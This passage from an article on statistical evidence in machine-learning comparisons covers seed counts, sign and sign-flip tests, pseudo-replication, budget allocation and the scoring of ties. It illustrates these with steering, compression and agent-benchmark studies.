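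The paper's other figures don't match these p-values. With 1,000 resamples, p < 0.001 means that no resample favoured the baseline. But on visual question answering, the lead over one baseline averaged 1.25 points, with a standard deviation of 0.96 across resamples, so about 100 resamples should have favoured the baseline, for a two-sided p-value of about 0.2. None of the twelve leads reaches the 3.3 standard deviations that p < 0.001 normally requires. The test set has about 3,000 items, though, and resampling only 500 makes the standard deviation about 2.4 times too large, so the correct p-values may still be very small.

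But even a correct p-value of 0.0001 would account only for uncertainty from the choice of test items. Every resample uses the same neurons and learned scaling factors, so the bootstrap can't show whether another seed or set of tuning data would have produced worse factors. It also treats each task separately, so it doesn't estimate how much the lead would vary on new tasks.

The study has better evidence on how much the choice of tuning data matters. On other datasets, Wang and colleagues relearned the scaling factors on ten random splits, tuning on 20% of the data and testing on the rest. Their method beat the same procedure on randomly chosen neurons by 0.6 to 1.9 points on average, and its scores had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.3 points across splits. The gains therefore don't seem to depend on one lucky tuning set, although every split used the same selected neurons.

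## How much can a few runs per cell show?

Pairing removes the noise that two methods share, but each method's score still has its own random variation from seeds, training examples and sampled text. Researchers usually reduce this variation by averaging a few runs per cell, often three or five. That is enough to reveal a large gap but gives little evidence about a small one.

### How often one run picks the better method

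Suppose method A is truly better than method B by d points, and each method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of s. A researcher runs each method once and picks the one with the higher score.

1. The difference between the two scores is d on average.
2. If the runs are independent, their variances add up to s² + s² = 2s², so the difference has a standard deviation of s√2.
3. A comes out ahead whenever the difference is above zero, and zero lies d/(s√2) standard deviations below the average.
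4. If the noise is normal, the probability of this is Φ(d/(s√2)), where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean.

For d = 1 and s = 2, d/(s√2) is 0.35 and the probability is 64%, not much better than a coin toss. Averaging n runs per method divides the standard deviation by √n, so the probability becomes Φ(d√n/(s√2)).

| Runs per method | Chance that the better method leads |
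|---|---|
| 1 | 64% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 5 | 79% |
| 10 | 87% |
| 22 | 95% |

Large gaps need far fewer runs. If d is four times s, a single run picks the better method 99.8% of the time.

A few runs are more likely to rank two methods correctly than to show that the ranking is correct. With five runs per method, A leads in 79% of such studies, but an unpaired t-test gives p < 0.05 in only about 11% of them.

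The √2 drops out if only one of the two scores varies, as in Yang and colleagues' DiffMean results, where the unsteered model's score doesn't depend on the training examples. For a concept with DiffMean's average gain of 0.027 and the usual standard deviation of 0.039 between sets of examples, one set would show an improvement about 76% of the time, and an average over five sets about 94% of the time.

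Reinforcement learning researchers faced this problem earlier, because their training runs take a lot of compute and the results vary widely between runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal and colleagues ran several methods 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and showed that comparisons based on a few runs were often unreliable. They recommended reporting confidence intervals, computed by resampling the runs within each game.

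### The sign-flip test and its floor

The exact sign-flip test is a paired test that doesn't assume normal noise. If two methods are equally good, swapping their labels on any one seed changes nothing except the sign of that seed's difference, so every pattern of signs is equally likely. With three seeds and differences of +2.0, +2.1 and +2.2, the test works like this:

1. List all 2³ = 8 ways of giving the three differences a plus or a minus.
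2. Compute the average for each pattern.
3. Count the patterns whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed 2.1. Only two qualify, all plus and all minus.
4. Divide by the number of patterns, which gives p = 2/8 = 0.25.

No set of three differences could have produced a smaller p-value. The observed pattern of signs and its mirror image always count toward the two-sided p-value, so the smallest possible value with n seeds is 2/2ⁿ, or 0.25 with three seeds.

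| Paired seeds | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.0078 |

A paired t-test on the same three differences gives p = 0.0008. The extra confidence comes from assuming that the noise is normal, and three values are too few to test that assumption. Bowyer and colleagues' warning about error bars from small samples applies even more strongly to three seeds.

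Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, applied the sign-flip test to a training method for agents that search for evidence. They had eight paired seeds and six main comparisons. In four of the comparisons, their method won on every seed, by an average of 3.86 to 5.80 points. All four have a p-value of 0.0078, the lowest the test can give with eight seeds. Correcting for six comparisons raises it to 0.047. With seven seeds, the corrected p-value would have been 0.094, above the usual 0.05 threshold, even if the method had won on every seed.

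The p-value also depends on the size of the differences. In the other two comparisons, their method won on six of the eight seeds with p = 0.33 and on five of the eight with p = 0.11. The comparison with fewer wins has the smaller p-value, presumably because its losses were small.

Pairing by seed only makes sense if runs with the same seed share something, such as training examples. If they share nothing, the researcher can shuffle all the scores between the two methods. With five runs per method, there are 252 ways to split the ten scores, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value falls to 2/252, or 0.008. With three runs per method, it is 2/20, or 0.10. The researcher should choose between the paired and unpaired tests before seeing the results.

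### What to report from three seeds

A sign-flip test on three seeds can't reach significance, but the results are still worth reporting. The simplest approach is to print all three differences, which takes little space and lets readers do their own analysis.

If the noise is symmetric, the range from the lowest to the highest of the three differences is a 75% confidence interval for the true difference. The range excludes the true difference only when all three values fall on the same side of it, which happens 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% of the time. With six seeds, the range would be a 97% interval.

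A 95% bootstrap interval over three seeds often just runs from the lowest score to the highest. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three seeds with replacement, and one of them is the lowest-scoring seed three times. That is 3.7% of resamples, more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end, so the interval extends to the lowest score. The same goes for the highest. *PMO-Dock* (Simonyan, Abrahamyan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for designing drug molecules, reports an average of 8.87 and a 95% interval from 8.20 to 10.20 for a method on one of its three-seed tasks, which is what seed scores of 8.2, 8.2 and 10.2 would give.

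The standard deviation of three values is a very poor estimate, and the true one could plausibly be half as large or six times as large. In a study with many cells, if the noise is the same in every cell, the researcher can get a better estimate by pooling, which means averaging the variances within the cells. Twelve cells with three seeds each then give 24 degrees of freedom (independent pieces of information about the noise) instead of 2. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 2 points, a cell's average lead must exceed 2.4 points to reach p = 0.05 with the pooled estimate, compared with about 5 points without pooling. The paper should state that it assumes equal noise, because the assumption may well be wrong. Whether to score a lead smaller than the noise as a tie is a separate choice (see "What counts as a tie, and how should ties be scored?").

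### Seeds that disagree about the winner

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) measures how often the winner changes from seed to seed between two compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which both store a model's weights at lower precision. Both methods use a small sample of text to decide how to compress the model, much as a steering vector depends on its training examples. Singh drew five samples, one per seed, and gave both methods the same sample each time. The eight cells come from testing four models on both MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems).

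The table gives GPTQ's accuracy minus AWQ's, in percentage points. The p-values come from the sign-flip test on Singh's differences. The last column shows how often the order of the five-seed averages reversed when Singh resampled the seeds and test questions together.

| Model | Test | Average | Range over seeds | Seeds against the average | Sign-flip p | Reversed on resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
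| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MMLU | −1.2 | −2.9 to +1.2 | 1 | 0.19 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | −9.7 | −11.1 to −8.0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | −3.1 | −9.1 to −0.9 | 0 | 0.06 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | +1.8 | −0.5 to +3.5 | 1 | 0.13 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | +0.6 | +0.1 to +1.2 | 0 | 0.06 | under 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | +0.6 | −2.3 to +2.2 | 1 | 0.50 | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | −1.7 | −4.7 to +1.8 | 1 | 0.25 | 4% |
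| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | −1.3 | −3.6 to +2.3 | 1 | 0.31 | 13% |

In five of the eight cells, each method beats the other on at least one seed. Yet in six of the eight, the order of the two methods' averages reversed in fewer than 5% of resamples. Three cells meet both conditions.

These results are compatible because a single seed can create a disagreement within a cell but rarely reverses the cell's average. Each of the five cells with a disagreement has exactly one seed that disagrees with the average, so 35 of the 40 single-seed comparisons agree with their cell's average. If every seed had a 7 in 8 chance of agreeing, about half of all cells would contain a disagreement with five seeds per cell, and 93% would with twenty. The share of seeds that disagree is easier to compare across studies than the number of cells with a disagreement, which grows with the number of seeds even when the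 methods stay the same.

The low reversal rates are weaker evidence than they look, because resampling can only reuse the five seeds that Singh drew. If one method wins on all five, no resample can reverse the average, however unusual those seeds were. Two equally good methods would produce that result one time in 16. In the Llama-3.1-8B MMLU cell, where one seed goes against the average, that seed would have to be drawn at least three times in five to reverse it, which happens in about 6% of resamples. Singh also warns that five seeds give the resampling limited resolution, and doesn't claim that five are enough in general.

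Pooling the standard deviation across cells would have worked badly here. The standard deviation of the paired differences was 0.5 points in the Qwen2.5-7B MMLU cell and 3.4 in the Llama-3.2-3B one. The pooled value of 2.0 would be about four times too large for the Qwen cell and much too small for the Llama cell.

### Thirty trials from three seeds

Some studies have far fewer runs than they appear to. In *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney (2026) studied how the order of two training datasets affects a model. Sweeney computed a correction to the weights that should turn the result of one order into the result of the other, then measured how much of the gap in loss (a measure of the model's error) it closed on held-out data. One experiment used six pairs of datasets, with three seeds per pair and ten trials per seed.

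Treating the 30 trials for each pair as independent gives 95% intervals that exclude zero for all six pairs. When Sweeney resampled whole seeds instead, keeping each seed's ten trials together, only three of the six intervals excluded zero. For one pair, the interval was 0.25 to 0.78 in the first analysis and −2.31 to 0.83 in the second.

Pseudo-replication means counting repeated measurements of the same unit as if they were separate units. Ten trials with one seed share whatever that seed determined, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. More trials give a more precise result for that seed, but they don't show what the result would have been with another seed. Researchers make the same mistake in a steering study if they build one vector, generate 240 responses with it and treat them as 240 tests of the method.

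Grouping trials by seed removes false precision, but it doesn't make up for having too few seeds. Sweeney calls three seeds too coarse for formal 95% intervals. For example, one pair's interval was 0.16 to 0.70 when trials were treated as independent and 0.13 to 0.54 when they were grouped by seed. Grouping narrowed the interval, when it should normally widen it.

The correction probably works. Sweeney repeated the experiment on six more pairs, and in all 36 combinations of pair and seed, the correction did better than a random change of the same size in the median trial. The 36 results are not independent, because the pairs share some datasets, but such consistency would be surprising if the correction did nothing. Three seeds are too few to establish how well it works on any particular pair.

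### Dividing a budget among runs, prompts and cells

More seeds would have helped Sweeney, but researchers with a fixed budget have to choose between runs, prompts and cells. Suppose a study has K cells, with R runs per cell, and every run in a cell uses the same P prompts. If the cells are independent, the variance of the average paired difference is

V(cell)/K + V(run)/(KR) + V(prompt)/(KP) + V(response)/(KRP)

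The four V's are the variances of the paired difference due to cells, runs, prompts and individual responses. Every term has the number of cells in its denominator, but extra runs reduce only the run and response terms, and extra prompts reduce only the prompt and response terms.

Singh's differences give a rough idea of the sizes. The standard deviation is about 3.4 points between cells, after subtracting the noise from seeds, and about 2.0 between seeds within a cell. Both figures include some noise from the test questions, so the formula reduces to its first two terms. With 40 runs of each method, the standard error would be:

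| Cells | Runs per cell | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1.73 |
| 8 | 5 | 1.24 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.82 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.62 |

Doubling the seeds in Singh's design, from five to ten in each of the eight cells, would lower the standard error only from 1.24 to 1.22. Doubling the cells would lower it to 0.88. Much of the variation between cells comes from one cell, where AWQ led by 9.7 points. Without that cell, the same design would have a standard error of about 0.60, which would fall to 0.55 with twice the seeds or 0.42 with twice the cells.

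If every run costs the same, one run in each of many cells always gives the most precise average. But a new cell usually has a setup cost, since the researcher has to prepare the task and tune each method's strength. Minimising the variance for a given total cost gives the best number of runs per cell:

R = √( (cost of setting up a cell / cost of a run) × V(run)/V(cell) )

If setting up a cell takes as much work as ten runs, the formula gives about two runs per cell with Singh's figures, and about five without the outlying cell. New seeds are therefore more useful when cells take a lot of work to set up and the difference between the methods is similar across cells. Without a second run, the researcher also can't tell whether a surprising result in one cell was noise, which the formula doesn't take into account.

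Adding prompts helps most when each cell has few of them. On MMLU, with about 14,000 questions, Singh found that the standard deviation between seeds was 1.6 to 5.9 times the standard error from the questions, so adding questions would have helped little. On GSM8K, with 1,000 questions, the two were about the same size. Steering studies often have far fewer prompts, so they may gain more from adding them. Meng and colleagues accounted for both kinds of noise by resampling seeds and groups of related questions together when they computed their intervals.

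Researchers can also get more from each run by varying several sources of noise at once. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier and colleagues found that, for the same amount of compute, varying as many sources as possible gave a better estimate than holding most of them fixed. In a steering study, this would mean drawing new training examples and a new seed for each run.

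This assumes the claim is about new tasks and models. If it is only about the cells in the table, V(cell) drops out of the formula, and more runs and prompts in those cells are a better use of the budget. For a claim about a category of tasks, Simonyan and colleagues resampled tasks and seeds together, because intervals from resampling only seeds describe one method on one task.

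## How many wins are enough?

Many papers summarize a results table by saying that the new method wins in most cells. A reader can check this count in a minute without knowing any variances. The strength of this evidence depends on how often two equally good methods would produce such a lopsided record by chance.

### Counting coin tosses

If two methods are equally good, each cell is like the toss of a fair coin. The sign test calculates how often fair coins would give a record at least as uneven as the observed one. For 10 wins and 2 losses:

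1. Twelve tosses can come out in 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely ways.
2. Count the ways to get at least 10 heads. There are 66 with exactly 10 heads, 12 with 11 and 1 with 12, which makes 79.
3. Double this to 158, because 10 wins for the other method would have been just as surprising.
4. Divide by 4,096, which gives p = 0.039.

The same steps give 0.0005 for 12 wins, 0.006 for 11 and 0.146 for 9. At the usual 0.05 threshold, 10 wins out of 12 are therefore enough and 9 are not. For n cells and L losses, where L is less than half of n, the formula is

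p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,L)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i cells out of n.

Leaving out the doubling gives a one-sided test, with half the p-value. The University of Cambridge course handout *Statistical significance for practical experiments* recommends the two-sided test because it is harder to pass and so less open to criticism. It also warns researchers never to switch to the one-sided test after a result has failed the two-sided one.

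| Cells | Wins needed for p < 0.05 | p with that many wins | p with one win fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | not possible | – | – |
| 6 | 6 | 0.031 | 0.219 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.016 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.008 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.039 | 0.180 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.021 | 0.109 |
| 11 | 10 | 0.012 | 0.065 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.039 | 0.146 |
| 13 | 11 | 0.022 | 0.092 |
| 14 | 12 | 0.013 | 0.057 |
| 15 | 12 | 0.035 | 0.118 |
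| 16 | 13 | 0.021 | 0.077 |
| 17 | 13 | 0.049 | 0.143 |
| 18 | 14 | 0.031 | 0.096 |
| 19 | 15 | 0.019 | 0.064 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.041 | 0.115 |

Five cells are too few to reach significance, just as five seeds are in the sign-flip test, because even five wins out of five give p = 0.0625. With six to eight cells, the method has to win every one.

These figures assume the cells are independent, which is doubtful when several share a model or a task (see "Are twelve cells really twelve pieces of evidence?").

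The same limit applies to the exact version of McNemar's test. To reach significance, it needs at least six prompts where only one method succeeds, and if there are exactly six, the same method must win them all. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) applies this limit to benchmarks of software agents. With 48 tasks, the smallest gap that can reach significance is 6/48, or 12.5 percentage points. On a benchmark with 33 tasks, it is 18.2 points. The best and worst agents on that benchmark were only 15.2 points apart, so no pair of agents could differ significantly.

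### Demšar's survey and his table

Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006) is the standard reference for comparing methods over many datasets. He surveyed papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning from 1999 to 2003 and found 174 that made relevant comparisons between methods. Judging by his percentages, about 10 of them reported plain counts of wins, ties and losses, and about 15 counted only statistically significant wins and losses.

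Demšar argues against counting only significant wins. If method A beats method B on each of 1,000 datasets, luck can't plausibly explain the result, even if no single win is significant. The same applies on a smaller scale. If a steering method leads in all 12 cells with p = 0.2 in each, it has no significant wins, but a sign test across the 12 cells gives p = 0.0005.

He thinks the sign test's main advantage is that it assumes little. The differences don't have to follow a normal distribution, and the scores don't need a common scale. This is useful for steering studies, which often report AxBench scores from 0 to 2 alongside ratings from 0 to 100. An average of the raw differences would depend almost entirely on the ratings, but a win counts the same on either scale.

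The drawback of the sign test is its low power to detect differences. Demšar simulated 1,000 studies, each with ten datasets drawn from a pool of forty, and compared the sign test with the Wilcoxon test and two forms of the t-test. The sign test detected differences least often, and he judged it "too weak to be generally useful".

Researchers should not use the table in Demšar's paper of the wins needed for significance as it stands. The table is labelled two-tailed (two-sided), but nearly all its values for the 0.05 level match an exact one-sided test. For example, five wins out of five count as significant in the table, which they would not in a two-sided test. For 8, 11, 13, 14, 16, 18 and 19 datasets, the table's threshold is one win lower than a two-sided test requires. The error is largest at 18 datasets, where the threshold of 13 wins has a two-sided p-value of 0.096.

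The error affects his own example. He compared a decision-tree program with a tuned version of itself on 14 datasets and credited the tuned version with 11 wins, counting one of two ties as a win (see "What counts as a tie, and how should ties be scored?"). He reports p < 0.05, but 14 coin tosses have 16,384 possible outcomes, and 1 + 14 + 91 + 364 = 470 of them have three losses or fewer, so the two-sided p-value is 940/16,384 = 0.057. A textbook table, Pearson Education's *Critical Values for the Sign Test* (2004), also allows at most two losses out of 14 for a significant result. The tuned version is probably better, because the Wilcoxon test, which also uses the relative sizes of the differences, is clearly significant on the same data.

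### When the better method fails the test

Suppose a method would win in 75% of all the cells that researchers might have chosen. That is a substantial advantage, but with 12 cells the method would get the 10 wins it needs for a significant result only 39% of the time. The table gives this chance for other win rates and numbers of cells.

| Cells | Wins needed | True win rate 60% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
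| 6 | 6 | 5% | 18% | 53% |
| 12 | 10 | 8% | 39% | 89% |
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 62% | 99% |
| 30 | 21 | 18% | 80% | over 99% |

A method with a 75% win rate needs about 30 cells for an 80% chance of a significant result, which is more than most steering studies have. With a dozen cells, the test reliably detects only methods that win in nearly all of them.

A record that falls short of significance therefore does not prove that two methods are equal. With 9 wins out of 12, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true win rate runs from 43% to 95%. The methods could be equally good, or one could be better in almost every comparison. Reporting this record as "no difference" would greatly overstate the evidence.

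Low power also means that significant results tend to overstate the effect. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, cites work by Card and colleagues showing that small samples exaggerate the effects they detect. Under the sign test, a 12-cell study needs at least 10 wins to reach significance, so when the true win rate is 75%, the studies that reach it have an average win rate of 87%.

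### Contrastive Covariance Steering

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) is a recent steering study with 12 cells. It starts from the problem that a difference-of-means vector can pick up more than the intended concept. If the example texts for a concept also tend to share a topic, the vector will push the model towards that topic too.

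Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), tries to filter this out:

1. Average the activations for each concept, then average those averages to get a common centre.
2. Take the displacement of the target concept's average from the centre.
3. Find the k directions in which the target's activations spread out most from the centre, after subtracting r times the average spread of the other concepts' activations.
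4. Keep only the part of the displacement that lies along those directions, and use it as the steering vector.

The researchers compared CCS with six activation steering methods on three models and four benchmarks. The benchmarks were AxBench, the Big Five personality traits (BIG5), a set of emotions, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are true and informative.

CCS beat all six baselines in all 12 cells when k and r were tuned for each concept, in 11 cells when k was fixed at 32, and in 10 when r was also fixed at 1. The table compares its scores with the best baseline's in the three BIG5 cells and one AxBench cell.

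| Cell | Scale | Best baseline | CCS, tuned | CCS, k fixed | CCS, k and r fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BIG5 | 0–100 | 82.9 | 83.1 | 81.2 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, BIG5 | 0–100 | 81.6 | 86.3 | 85.9 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, BIG5 | 0–100 | 77.2 | 82.4 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AxBench | 0–2 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

The 10 wins are probably the fairest of the three counts, because with k and r fixed, CCS had only its strength to tune, just like the difference-of-means baseline. For fully tuned CCS, Xenos and colleagues also chose k and r for each concept from many combinations. They used cross-validation, but on the same prompts that they used for evaluation, so the extra settings may have made CCS look slightly better than it is.

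CCS still does well when wins are counted this way. It beats Linear-AcT, the strongest baseline on BIG5, by 10–2 (p = 0.039), difference-of-means by 11–1 (p = 0.006), and each of the other four baselines by 12–0. However, much of the size of its lead comes from tuning. In the Gemma AxBench cell, the lead shrinks from 0.31 to 0.17 when both settings are fixed.

The narrowest of the 12 tuned wins is 83.1 against 82.9, on the BIG5 test with Llama. It counts as much as the wins on AxBench, where CCS scored 48% to 70% higher than the best baseline. The models always picked the most probable token, so rerunning the same prompts should give almost the same scores, but new prompts might well reverse a lead of 0.2. If the paired differences had a standard deviation of 20 points across the test's 459 prompts, the standard error would be 20/√459 = 0.93, more than four times the lead. Scoring this comparison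 as a loss would still leave 11 wins out of 12.

The BIG5 wins also depend on a quality threshold. For each trait, Xenos and colleagues report the strongest effect among the steering strengths that scored above 85 out of 100 on both fluency and relevance to the prompt. When they raised the threshold to 90, Linear-AcT improved on the unsteered model by an average of 25% across the three models, compared with 17% for CCS, so Linear-AcT must have led in at least one of the three cells. That comparison slightly favours Linear-AcT, because its average leaves out one of the five traits on Gemma, where none of its steering strengths met the threshold. On emotions, CCS led at every threshold they tried.

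### Prompting and the human study

The 12 wins are all against other activation methods. Prompting beat CCS on AxBench on all three models, for example by 1.03 to 0.84 on Gemma. CCS led in the other nine cells, so its record against prompting is 9–3, with p = 0.146.

The most useful part of this result is that all three losses are on the same benchmark, AxBench. The p-value doesn't take this into account. AxBench's concepts are often very specific, and SteerEval also found that prompting's advantage was largest on specific targets. The losses are therefore more likely to reflect a real difference between kinds of task than bad luck in three cells.

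The nine wins may also overstate how well CCS would do against better prompts. The prompting baseline was a short instruction, "Focus on incorporating {concept} throughout your responses", and in SteerScope a similar instruction did clearly worse than prompts written for each concept. On TruthfulQA, prompting lowered Gemma's score from 79.5 to 71.9, so the prompt CCS beat there was worse than no steering.

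Xenos and colleagues also checked their judge against people. They asked 23 raters to score 296 responses on ten AxBench concepts, without telling them which method produced each one. The raters' average scores put CCS, three of the baselines and the unsteered model in the same order as the judge's scores did. CCS averaged 1.01 with both the raters and the judge, well ahead of the next method. This is good evidence that its lead on AxBench is not just a quirk of the judge, but the raters did not score any responses from the other three benchmarks or from prompting.

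In response-by-response comparisons, CCS won on 58% to 67% of the instructions, depending on the opponent. The lower figure is about 33 wins out of 57. If the other 24 were all losses, the sign test would give p = 0.29, but if 12 were losses and 12 were ties that the test excluded, it would give p = 0.002. This makes a win rate hard to interpret without the number of losses and ties. The raters also judged each aspect separately, and CCS's advantage came from expressing the concept more strongly, though its responses were somewhat less fluent and relevant.

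### What a win count hides

A win count leaves out the size of each difference. The Cambridge handout gives the example of two systems that estimate the weight of elephants. The systems could do equally well on the sign test even if one occasionally made huge errors. A steering method that wins narrowly in ten cells but produces gibberish in the other two still passes the sign test.

A win count also leaves out the noise within each cell, and results tables often do too. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) surveyed 71 studies of a technique for training on data in which some categories are rare. Of these, 58 gave results for each dataset and 42 put the best value in bold, but only 24 gave standard deviations. Readers of most of the tables therefore can't tell whether the bolded value leads by more than the variation between runs.

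Noise in the cells usually makes a better method's record look worse. In the previous section's example, the better method leads 64% of the time with one run per method. If it is better by the same amount in all 12 cells, it has only a 13% chance of winning 10 or more. With five runs per method, the chance rises to 51%. A method that is better everywhere may therefore have a mediocre win count from single runs.

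The choice of cells can also make a useless method look good. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a collection of datasets for classifying sequences of measurements, demonstrates this with a deliberately silly method. The method drops the first quarter of every sequence and then applies the standard baseline. It beat the baseline on all 20 datasets picked for the purpose. The sign test would give p = 0.000002 for that record, although the method is clearly not an improvement across the full archive.

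*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) found that selective choice of datasets can distort a method's apparent performance even as the number of datasets grows, so a larger table is only a partial safeguard. The paper uses "cherry-picking" for both accidental and deliberate selection, and a reader usually can't tell which has happened. Researchers can prevent deliberate selection by fixing the list of tasks and models before seeing any results and reporting all of them.

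The choice of benchmarks can decide the win count, even when it is made honestly. Nothing suggests that Xenos and colleagues picked theirs to favour CCS. But each benchmark adds three cells, and all three may well go the same way, as they did on AxBench. With two more benchmarks like AxBench, CCS's 9–3 record against prompting could easily have been 9–9.

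## What counts as a tie, and how should ties be scored?

The sign test assumes that every cell has a winner, but two methods sometimes get the same score, or scores so close that calling one the winner seems unreasonable. How researchers handle these cells can change a win rate by 30 percentage points and determine whether a result is significant.

### Four kinds of tie

Ties have several causes:

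- Both methods fail completely and get the lowest possible score (a floor tie).
- Both methods succeed completely and get the highest possible score (a ceiling tie).
- The methods differ, but rounding or a coarse judging scale gives them the same number.
- The scores differ, but by less than the noise, or by less than anyone cares about.

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, report their ties in unusual detail. They compared seven AI research agents on eight machine-learning tasks, and six AI systems plus a human reference on nine biomedical tasks. They rounded every score to three decimals because the published scores had no more than three, and the extra digits in their own results would have broken ties unfairly.

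With seven entries, each task has 21 pairs. On the machine-learning tasks, 4 of the 168 pairs tied. Three were floor ties on one task, where three agents all had an improvement of 0.000. The scoring set negative improvements to zero, so an agent that made the code worse would tie with one that achieved nothing. In the fourth tie, both scores were 0.014, and more decimal places would probably have separated them.

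On the biomedical tasks, 6 of the 189 pairs tied, all at middling scores and probably because of rounding. Yu and colleagues excluded a tenth task because its data gave away the answers. Five of the seven entries scored a perfect 1.000 on it, so including it would have added 10 ties at the maximum score, more than the other nine tasks combined.

The way to reduce ties depends on their cause. Harder tasks break ties at the ceiling, and easier tasks break ties at the floor. Keeping more decimals helps when rounding causes ties. Demšar warns against rounding differences to one or two decimals before a Wilcoxon test, because the resulting ties make the test less able to detect a difference. When the judging scale is coarse, averaging over more prompts makes exact ties rarer.

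### One record, three rules

Suppose a new steering method has 7 wins, 1 loss and 4 ties against a baseline.

| Rule for ties | Wins counted | Win rate | Sign test p | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 7 of 8 | 88% | 0.070 | When the methods differ, which one is usually better? |
| Split them evenly | 9 of 12 | 75% | 0.146 | How often would the new method come out ahead if a coin toss settled each tie? |
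| Count them against the new method | 7 of 12 | 58% | 0.77 | How often does the new method actually improve on the baseline? |

The last question matters to someone who already uses the baseline and would have to spend time or money to switch. But the p-value of 0.77 is misleading because it comes from comparing the win count with fair coin tosses, and two equally good methods that often tie will each win fewer than half the cells. Counting ties as wins for the new method instead would give it 11 of 12 and p = 0.006.

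The usual sign test drops ties, just as McNemar's test ignores prompts on which both methods succeed or both fail. Demšar prefers to split ties evenly between the two methods, because he sees a tie as evidence that they are equally good. If the number of ties is odd, he ignores one.

The choice matters in his own example, where the tuned decision-tree program has 10 wins, 2 losses and 2 ties. Splitting the ties gives 11–3 and p = 0.057, while dropping them gives 10–2 and p = 0.039. One of the ties is a ceiling tie, on a dataset where both versions score 1.000. The tuned version could not have won there, so it seems wrong to count that dataset as evidence against it.

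Demšar is right that ties are evidence of similarity. A method with 8 wins, no losses and 92 ties doesn't change much. But ties don't indicate which method is better. For this record, dropping them gives p = 0.008, while splitting them evenly gives 54 wins out of 100 and p = 0.48. The new method is probably better but seldom makes a difference, and a single p-value can't convey both.

Splitting ties also overstates how much the win counts of two equal methods would vary by chance, because it treats the 92 ties as coin tosses that happened to split evenly. For a test of which method is better, dropping ties is preferable, as long as the paper reports how many there were.

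The rule for scoring ties can also change a ranking. Yu and colleagues count a tie as a win for neither side. On the machine-learning tasks, an agent called The AI Scientist-v2 won 27 of its 48 comparisons, tied 3 and lost 18, which put it fourth at 56.2%. Two rivals had 28 wins, 20 losses and no ties, a win rate of 58.3%. If each tie counted as half a win, The AI Scientist-v2 would have 59.4% and move up to second.

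### The ties inside AxBench's win rates

AxBench reports win rates as well as average scores. Wu and colleagues compared each method with SAEs on every concept and counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. The weakest method was the supervised steering vector (SSV), which learns a vector that makes the sample responses more probable. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, SSV averaged 0.001 out of 2 but had a 32.0% win rate against SAEs.

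Ties explain this odd combination, and the published figures are enough to work out roughly how many there were:

1. A concept's score is the average of five held-out responses, and any response that doesn't score 0 scores at least 1. A concept with even one success therefore scores at least 0.2.
2. An average that rounds to 0.001 is below 0.0015, so the scores of all 500 concepts add up to less than 0.75.
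3. Since 0.75/0.2 = 3.75, at most three concepts have a nonzero score, and SSV can have beaten the SAEs on at most three.
4. A win rate of 32.0% on 500 concepts is 160 points. With no wins, that takes 320 ties. With three wins, it takes 314.

SSV and the SAEs must therefore have tied at zero on about 63% or 64% of the concepts. This inference from the published averages assumes that a concept's score is the plain average of its five responses. SSV's record would be at most 3 wins, about 180 losses and almost 320 ties. Its win rate would be below 2% if the ties were dropped. A method that scored zero on every concept would also have a win rate of about 32% at this layer.

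The same problem makes closer results hard to interpret. DiffMean's win rate at this layer was 55.2%, so it had 52 more wins than losses. That could be 276 wins and 224 losses with no ties, which gives a sign test p-value of about 0.02. It could also be 152 wins, 100 losses and 248 ties, which gives a p-value of about 0.001 when the ties are dropped.

The win rates in the paper's text also differ from those in its table. The text reports 88.0% for ReFT-r1 and 61.6% for DiffMean, while the table's averages are 81.8% and 58.7%. A different rule for ties could explain the gap, but so could figures left over from an earlier draft.

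Papers should report wins, ties and losses separately so that readers can calculate a win rate under any rule for scoring ties. They can't recover these counts from a win rate alone.

### Ties from human and model judges

People who compare two responses side by side can often call a tie too. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) studies such comparisons, including votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers. Lee discards ties and describes this as a best case, because ties give no information about direction and keeping them can't make a difference easier to detect.

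For a 90% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level, Lee gives the approximate number of judgments as

n ≈ 2.63/δ²

where δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%. A win rate of 56% therefore requires 2.63/0.06², or about 731 judgments. This figure excludes ties. Lee found that ties were concentrated among closely matched models, and that other ways of coding them raised the number of judgments needed.

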